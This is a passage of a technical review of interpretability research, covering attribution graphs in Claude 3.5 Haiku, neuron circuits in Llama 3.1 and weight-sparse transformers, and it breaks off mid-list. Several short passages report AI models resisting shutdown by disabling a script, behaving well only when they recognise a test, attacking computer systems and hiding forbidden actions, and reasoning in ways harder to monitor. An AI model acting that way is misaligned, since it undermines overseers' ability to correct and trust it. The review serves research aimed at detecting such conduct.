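The nodes of the full graph, which the team calls an attribution graph, are active features, prompt tokens, error terms and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges. If "say Austin" features supply 0.8 of the input to the "Austin" logit, "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" to the "Austin" logit has a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24.

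A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths that connect them. With the scaled edges in a matrix P, and I for the identity matrix, one calculation gives the influence between every pair of nodes:

B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

Removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

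The researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic clustering method they tried was good enough. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three different features were active on "Digital". The researchers put them in one group because only the word's first letter mattered here. Grouping by hand makes it easy to find the explanation one expects, but Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention.

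### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". Direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" skip the state, so the replacement model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps. A late-layer feature also lowers the logit of "Austin" when that word is likely to come next, much as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name.

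Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in Haiku itself by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital" directly, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

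The researchers then ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland, where California takes the place of Texas. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required injecting the new features more strongly.

The swap is good evidence for the Texas step, because the prompt still contains "Dallas" and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. The swap does not measure how much that link contributes in an ordinary run, since a strong enough injection could overpower it. Arora and colleagues have since repeated the Dallas example using neurons.

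When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. Some of the measured effects on other features are therefore less informative than they look, and the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could write a line of verse and look for a rhyme only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to work this way when they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

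The researchers traced back from "rabbit" and found important features on the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the line by promoting features for comparisons, which promoted "like".

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature from another poem, at each token in turn. The intervention changed the last word only when they applied it at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with a silver moon casting its gentle light, and the model had originally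 ended the second line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

This is strong evidence that the features at the newline shape the whole line rather than just predict its ending. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word, so it is less clear how often Haiku plans like this.

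### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph contains several routes that work in parallel. One uses approximate values, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, through a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes sums ending in 5. Together, these two routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

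The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Writing this input as h,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1+4 and 2+3. Both terms on the left would then be above the threshold, so at least one on the right would be too, and the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can therefore detect a sum in a single step from the two numbers. It first needs features for particular combinations.

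Inhibiting the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit route and left the rough sum mostly intact. The model then answered 98, keeping the tens digit but taking the last digit from 9 + 9. This pattern is not reliable, since inhibiting "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

The same table entry is also active outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

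When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so the model had not used that method. The researchers point out that a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process that it may not be able to describe. Haiku's explanation came after the answer and could not have influenced it, so the example provides little evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

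### How much the graphs leave out

Haiku's transcoder has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graph shows what the transcoder fails to reconstruct as error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced further back. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders of the same total size.

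The part that the features do capture may also behave differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful but imperfect guide to which experiments will work. When they made the same changes in the adjusted replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew from layer to layer, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones. The sizes of the effects diverged far more than their directions.

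Freezing the attention patterns also limits the graph, which shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues encountered this limit when they asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features in all three languages. But the features for "opposite" seemed to act mainly by changing where heads attend, so the step from "small" to "large" was missing from the graph.

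Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. They also warn against using the method to certify a model as safe. It could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing suspicious would be only weak evidence that a model is harmless.

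### Connections that hold for every prompt

Part of each edge does not depend on the prompt. For two features at the same token, the direct connection through the residual stream depends only on their weights, so it can be calculated once for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the model's circuits from these connections, but found that many of the largest weights joined unrelated features. Millions of features share the residual stream, and two of them can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text.

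To remove these accidental connections, they multiplied the weight V between features i and j by a measure of how often the two are active together:

adjusted weight = V · E[a(i) a(j)] / E[a(j)]

where E is an average over many texts. If the features are never active together, the result is 0, however large V is. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But the ranking came to depend heavily on the choice of texts, and some connections with tiny weights moved to the top.

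Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, use only the weights that stand out. Their method, WeightLens, describes a transcoder feature in three steps:

1. Compare the feature's input direction with every token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens whose match is an extreme outlier.
2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually large weights into this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
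3. Run each of these tokens through the model, and keep only those that really activate the feature.

This method needs no collection of texts and no second language model to write the description. For features that respond to particular words regardless of context, the descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods.

Many features do depend on context, and for these Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens, which follows the signal back through attention heads. The contribution of an earlier token is

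contribution = attention weight × (what the head copies from that token · the feature's input direction)

CircuitLens groups the examples that activate a feature by the attention heads and earlier features that caused the activation. Within each group, it hides the tokens that contributed little and gives the rest to a language model, which describes what they have in common. A feature with two unrelated triggers can then get a description of each.

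CircuitLens takes the attention weight as given, so it still doesn't explain why the head attended to that token. Connections between features may also help researchers choose interventions. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering the feature (raising or lowering its activation by hand) will change the model's behaviour.

### Is the detail worth the cost?

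Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers can reuse it for any number of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced person can find the key mechanisms in a good graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. With *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released tools that let others produce such graphs for popular models with public weights.

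Their main argument for this approach is that thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part of explaining a model. Someone who already suspects that a model represents Texas can check with a simple linear probe. The Dallas example supports this argument only weakly, because most people would guess the Texas step. The rhyme supports it better, because the researchers expected the model to improvise and the graph led them to the newline token. They acknowledge that they did not register their predictions in advance, so the claim that the graphs surprised them rests on their own judgement.

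In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that progress towards that goal, both their own and others', had disappointed them. They see no sign that the approximation error of learned features is going away, and backup components make ablation results harder to interpret. Most existing methods also struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long written reasoning and tool use. An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, but an agent may write thousands of tokens before it does anything of interest.

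They propose to work on problems "on the critical path to AGI going well" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and to measure progress on "proxy tasks" with a clear test of success. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

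Their other main example did require access to the model's activations, but not a circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When an Anthropic team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

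Nanda and colleagues count the discovery of planning inside models among the field's successes, and they call attribution graphs a "standard tool" for anyone who already has the transcoders. They cannot rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, but they object to judging it by the size of its approximation error rather than by what people can do with the result.

One could reply that the uses of a discovery are hard to foresee, and that nobody would have found the rhyme features by working towards a practical test. Nanda and colleagues allow for this with periods of open exploration, ideally about two weeks long, after which the researcher must find an objective test of what they have learned. They report that Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, also values such tests at the end of a project but finds them less helpful during it.

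A year later, Anthropic's team had also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

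Lindsey attributes the change to what safety work now needs. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

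This weakens one part of DeepMind's case. Reading the written reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, but it will suffice less often if more of the reasoning happens inside the model. That is a reason to look at activations, though not necessarily to trace whole circuits. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved "Jacobian lens", which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model is using mid-computation. Such a tool might reveal "Texas" without a transcoder, but it would not show which earlier features led to it or what effects followed.

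How much work tracing takes also depends on whether it needs a second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable as they are, so researchers can study the network directly. Ameisen and colleagues had noted that their graphs can be built from neurons, but in their comparisons neurons did substantially worse than transcoders of either kind.

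## Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1: circuits of individual neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoders, choosing which neurons to keep by the size of their activations. But a neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. Arora and colleagues note that the comparison left out a simpler test, tracing neurons by their estimated effect on the output. They ran that test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that its neurons gave circuits as small and as faithful as those made of sparse-autoencoder features, without needing a second network or its error term.

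### The agreement task

The test comes from the benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used to compare features with neurons. Each prompt stops before a verb, and the model has to choose the singular or plural form. "The parents" calls for "are", and the counterfactual "The parent" calls for "is". Three of the four sets of sentences add a second noun that could mislead the model. For example, the verb after "The athlete that the managers like" must agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers".

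For each set, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. They set all other neurons to their average activations and measured faithfulness and completeness with the logit difference between the two verb forms. Only neurons count as nodes in this test, so the attention heads keep running. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had instead tested attention heads and left every MLP in place.

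### Before and after the down-projection

A neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream x:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are weight vectors that belong to the neuron. SiLU(z) is z · σ(z), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). It is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, so the first factor works as a gate on the second. The down-projection then combines the activations of all the neurons in the layer into the MLP's output:

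m = Σ hᵥ wᵥ

Each neuron v in a layer adds its activation times a fixed vector wᵥ to the layer's output vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer has 14,336 neurons, and its output vector has 4,096 coordinates.

Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of m as their "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the activations h instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron with an activation of 6 has the output vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so it writes 3 to each of four coordinates. A circuit of neurons can keep this signal with one node, while a circuit of output coordinates needs four, each of which also carries whatever other neurons wrote to that coordinate.

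Arora and colleagues suspect that the cause is the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the output, so one could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and still have a model that computes the same function. Rotating the neurons in the same way would change the function, so training may favor aligning useful quantities with single neurons.

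### RelP: one backward pass

Arora and colleagues first scored the neurons with integrated gradients, averaging over ten backward passes, but still needed somewhat larger circuits of neurons than of features. They closed the gap with RelP (relevance patching), which another team developed at about the same time. RelP changes only the backward pass, where it treats one factor of each nonlinear operation as a constant.

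| Operation | Formula | Frozen factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | xᵢ / √(ε + average of x²) | The denominator |
| SiLU | z · σ(z) | σ(z) |
| Attention | Σ (attention weight × value) | The attention weights |

Ameisen and colleagues had also frozen the denominators and the attention weights, but they replaced the MLPs with a transcoder. RelP keeps the original MLPs and freezes σ(z).

The SiLU row shows why a frozen factor can work better than the true slope. At z = −1.28, the function reaches its minimum of −0.28. Its slope there is 0, so a score based on the ordinary gradient attributes none of the output to z. With σ(z) frozen at 0.22, the slope is 0.22 and the score is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which equals the difference between the output at z and the output at 0.

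The product inside each neuron needs a further correction, the half rule, which comes from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. Take z = 2 and u · x = 3, with σ(z) frozen at 0.88. The activation is 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 5.28 for the gate and 5.28 for the other factor, which is twice the activation in total. RelP halves both gradients, so each factor scores 2.64 and the total is 5.28. Without this correction, a path's score would double at every MLP it passes through, so the score for a path through ten MLPs would be 1,024 times too large.

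A neuron's score is then

score = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

where v is its activation on the original prompt, v′ its activation on the counterfactual, and m the logit difference, with the gradient taken through the frozen operations. When there is no counterfactual, v′ is zero, and the half rule ensures that the model's output passes back from layer to layer without loss or surplus. With pairs of prompts the sum is only approximate, because the frozen factors come from the original prompt and would have been different on the other one.

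RelP's scores leave out a neuron's effect on where a head attends. To find out whether such simplifications distorted the results, Arora and colleagues tested every circuit in the original model, with nothing frozen.

### About 200 neurons

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, so the circuit includes less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752 neurons. RelP improved feature circuits only slightly when the autoencoders were trained on MLP outputs, and not at all when they were trained on the residual stream. It was also the best attribution method in Arora and colleagues' tests on the MIB benchmark.

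The completeness score shows that, at least for these sentences, the other neurons could not replace the circuit. The model lost almost all of its preference for the correct verb when the circuit's neurons were set to their average values.

Arora and colleagues repeated the search without paired prompts, using only the original sentences and a baseline of zero, and neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives. Avoiding paired prompts matters for ordinary text, where a natural counterfactual is often hard to write.

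The connections are much less compact. To score an edge, the researchers multiplied the later neuron's score by the share of its activation that came from the earlier neuron. If a neuron scored 1.2 and got a quarter of its activation from an earlier neuron, the edge between them would score 0.3. They also blocked gradients through the MLPs in between, so that each score measured only a direct effect. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. That graph is too large for a person to read, and the researchers also list the number of neurons as a limitation. They have since built a pipeline, ADAG, that groups and describes the neurons automatically.

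### From Dallas to Austin again

Subject-verb agreement depends on little more than the number of one noun. To study a task with an intermediate step, Arora and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had already traced the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits as the metric and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the total.

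The circuit for the Dallas question contained 257 neurons. The researchers labeled them with existing descriptions. A language model had written 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and a second model had picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. The researchers chose 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six groups in a different model with a different method.

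Some of the neurons fit their groups loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". The account does not cover the remaining 234 neurons, about nine in ten.

Arora and colleagues tested the groups by steering, which meant multiplying the activations in one group by a factor between −4 and 4 and looking at the model's most likely answers. Five of the six groups changed the top answer in the way their labels suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. The researchers chose the factor separately for each group, so the test shows that each of the five can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much each contributes without steering.

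Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice the normal level on all 50 questions. On most of them, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had evidently computed the state by then, and changing the neuron stopped it from getting from the state to its capital.

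### The case against neurons

A small and faithful circuit can still be hard to understand. Neuron 8079 might do something quite different in a text about medicine or software, and prompts about capitals would not show this.

Researchers had good reasons to expect this. Anthropic (2023) concluded from its early work with learned features that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In one of its studies that year, a rater scored neurons in a small one-layer model on how well a hypothesis could explain each one. The median score was 0 out of 14, meaning the rater had no hypothesis. An OpenAI project, also in 2023, had a language model write explanations for neurons and counted about 1.7% of the neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

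In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still treat polysemantic neurons, which respond to several distinct concepts, as a fundamental obstacle. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) described the difficulty in causal terms in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*: each neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation, and the context determines which ones.

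Superposition would explain why. It would also make the pairing of concepts close to arbitrary, since any two that rarely occur together could share a neuron. We could then learn nothing about what else a neuron responds to from the fact that it responds to cat faces.

### The car and the dogs

In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This example persuaded many researchers.

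If that interpretation is right, some later neuron has to add up the dog neurons in the right proportions to get "car" back, since otherwise the network has stored something it never uses. In the October essay, Cammarata reports that no neuron does this, and now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition. The two had shown no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none published since.

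The essay also offers a different explanation for why almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames the architecture and weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, but with later architectural improvements, and could then easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer.

Superposition should get worse when a network has fewer neurons, so Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks did not combine unrelated things. A single neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each. This is better evidence than the reinterpreted circuit because it tests the theory where superposition should be strongest. The evidence still comes from one family of image classifiers, and "easily interpretable" is Cammarata's own judgement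 in a self-described informal essay.

Cammarata proposes that most language-model neurons that look polysemantic began by detecting one thing and then expanded to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Without the middle step, the first and last seem unrelated. A neuron's positive and negative activations add opposite vectors to the residual stream, so Cammarata counts them separately, as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

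### Keeping 8% of the activations

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. From a starting loss of 2.0, that increase would typically lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6%.

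Most weak activations therefore matter little to average performance. Many are probably responses to inputs that only resemble what the neuron mainly detects, which could explain why lists of everything that activates a neuron looked so mixed. But the test removes all the weak activations at once, so some of their effects may have cancelled out.

To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activation and which later ones used its output. They clustered these small circuits into groups they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

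Research agents (language models that run their own experiments) wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways.

- **Detection.** A judge model saw the description and decided whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real values. This recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that they judged possible to recover.
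- **Synthesis.** A model wrote new text from the description, and the text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of the three tests. Random text is rarely about Colorado, so even a vague description would pass. A harder version would use near misses, such as passages about Utah. Simulation is more demanding because the model has to predict how strongly the neuron activates at each token, though the test covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active. Synthesis shows that the description captures something that activates the neuron, but it can't rule out other causes.

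High scores like these should also be compared with scores for units that ought to be meaningless, because a capable language model can find a theme in almost any collection of texts. Tigges and colleagues include baselines made of random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. The margin by which neurons outscore these directions is therefore stronger evidence for neurons than the scores themselves.

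### How the share changes with size

The 2.9% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose because the largest model has 36 times as many in total. The table gives the results for dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLPs.

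| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when its shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit.

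The router may be partly responsible for how selective neurons in the experts look. Their strongest activations fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but a neuron that receives only a few kinds of token can hardly respond to many. In two MoE models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

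This is consistent with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. Those neurons account for one choice between two verb forms in sentences built from templates, while the 286,000 have to preserve the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, on any text. A researcher with a narrow question may get a short list of neurons even in a large model, but a full account of how the model predicts a single token seems harder to reach as models grow.

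*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the issue of which test prompts to use. One purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, which may appear only in unfamiliar situations. An average loss gives such situations almost no weight. If a weak activation mattered in one text out of a million, removing it would barely change the average.

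### Counting what a neuron writes

Goodfire's tests mostly concern when a neuron is active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, instead examines what the neuron adds to the model's output. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector, so two unrelated inputs can lead to the same contribution.

Their main illustration is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But in both cases it adds "John", because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. The automated description of when the neuron is active, which comes from the collection Arora and colleagues used, does not mention the name.

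Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced in July. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here measure how small changes at one layer affect what the model computes later. According to Anthropic, the lens uses a linear map for each layer that averages these tables over many token positions. Applying the map to a neuron's output vector produces a list of the words that the neuron promotes.

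Shone and Dunlap then counted how often a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. This happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The figure is a share of cases, not neurons, and it does not count a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts in different texts. The count could also miss a contribution that matches no word and that only later neurons use, because the lens finds concepts that the model is ready to output as words.

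They also examined two other objections to using neurons as the units of a circuit. One is that layers may represent the same concept differently, so that neurons in different layers could not be compared directly. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The other objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Arora and colleagues largely agree, because they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read how the model recalled it. Changing one neuron did stop the model from naming a capital, but it left the model's knowledge of Texas in place, so that neuron is not an exception. This spread makes it harder to delete a fact by pruning, even if every neuron is readable.

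### One concept or two

Cammarata acknowledges that whether neurons are meaningful units depends on the standard one uses. The 90% estimate changes with how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When only strong activations were considered, about 97% of neurons in the sets Cammarata examined most closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small.

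Tools can also report a second concept that a neuron doesn't represent. Cammarata's software listed several unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but on inspection the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The software analyzed only the preceding text, so it didn't detect the connection.

Even with perfect tools, someone has to decide what counts as one concept. An English idiom and its French equivalent could count as one or two. The "John" neuron is harder to classify because it has two concepts judging by the texts that activate it, but only one judging by the word it adds. Under Goodfire's method, it might well have two modes, because the earlier neurons that recognise hacking tools are presumably not the ones that recognise Gospels. Cammarata's 90% and Anthropic's 1% therefore can't be compared as if they measured the same property.

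These figures are strong evidence against the 2023 view that neurons are mostly unreadable. If networks combined concepts arbitrarily, short descriptions would not predict strong activations this well, and unrelated concepts would appear together in far more than 1% of the outputs. Whether neurons are better units than learned features is a separate question. Arora and colleagues compared the two directly and found them equal in circuit size and faithfulness, but did not compare how well people or models could describe the nodes.

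Testing only whether neurons are useful avoids the question of what counts as a concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their descriptions, their most activating texts and their outputs, with no further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

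## Closing quotation marks: pruning a model trained with few connections

Arora and colleagues looked for readable circuits in a model that was not trained to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small language models in which nearly every weight is zero. The models complete Python code, and one of their circuits, which picks the right quotation mark to close a string, is small enough to draw in full.

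### Keeping only the largest weights

A neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. If each neuron can keep only a few of these connections, the network can't easily spread one concept over many coordinates, and a person has far fewer connections to trace.

Gao and colleagues enforced this limit throughout training. After each update, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two weights and an update leaves 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the last two become zero. These two still receive gradients, so either can return if a later update makes it large enough. All weights can be nonzero at first, and the limit tightens over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be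 nonzero.

### Twenty tasks and a learned mask

To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model must choose between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string. In others, it must determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, or whether a variable holds a set or a string.

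A node is one MLP neuron, one coordinate of a head's query, key or value, or one coordinate of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. Gao and colleagues call these coordinates channels. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

Like Edge Pruning, the search learns a mask, but over nodes instead of edges. Each node has a parameter τ between −1 and 1. It stays on when τ is positive, and otherwise takes its average activation over the pretraining text. The search minimises

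loss = cross-entropy on the task + λ × number of nodes kept

A switch that jumps from off to on has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not train it directly. The backward pass therefore uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Afterwards, the researchers adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). They also rescale and shift the final logits because the pruned models were badly calibrated, though they concede that this step may not be principled. They repeat the search 256 times for each model and task to tune its settings.

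Using averages over all pretraining text also reveals parts of a circuit that patching between paired prompts would miss. In the set-or-string task, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would not reveal the part of the circuit that copies that name.

### From the opening mark to the closing one

When code ends in `print("hello`, the next token should be `")`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in four steps.

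1. The embedding of the opening token, `("` or `('`, records the kind of mark in the residual stream.
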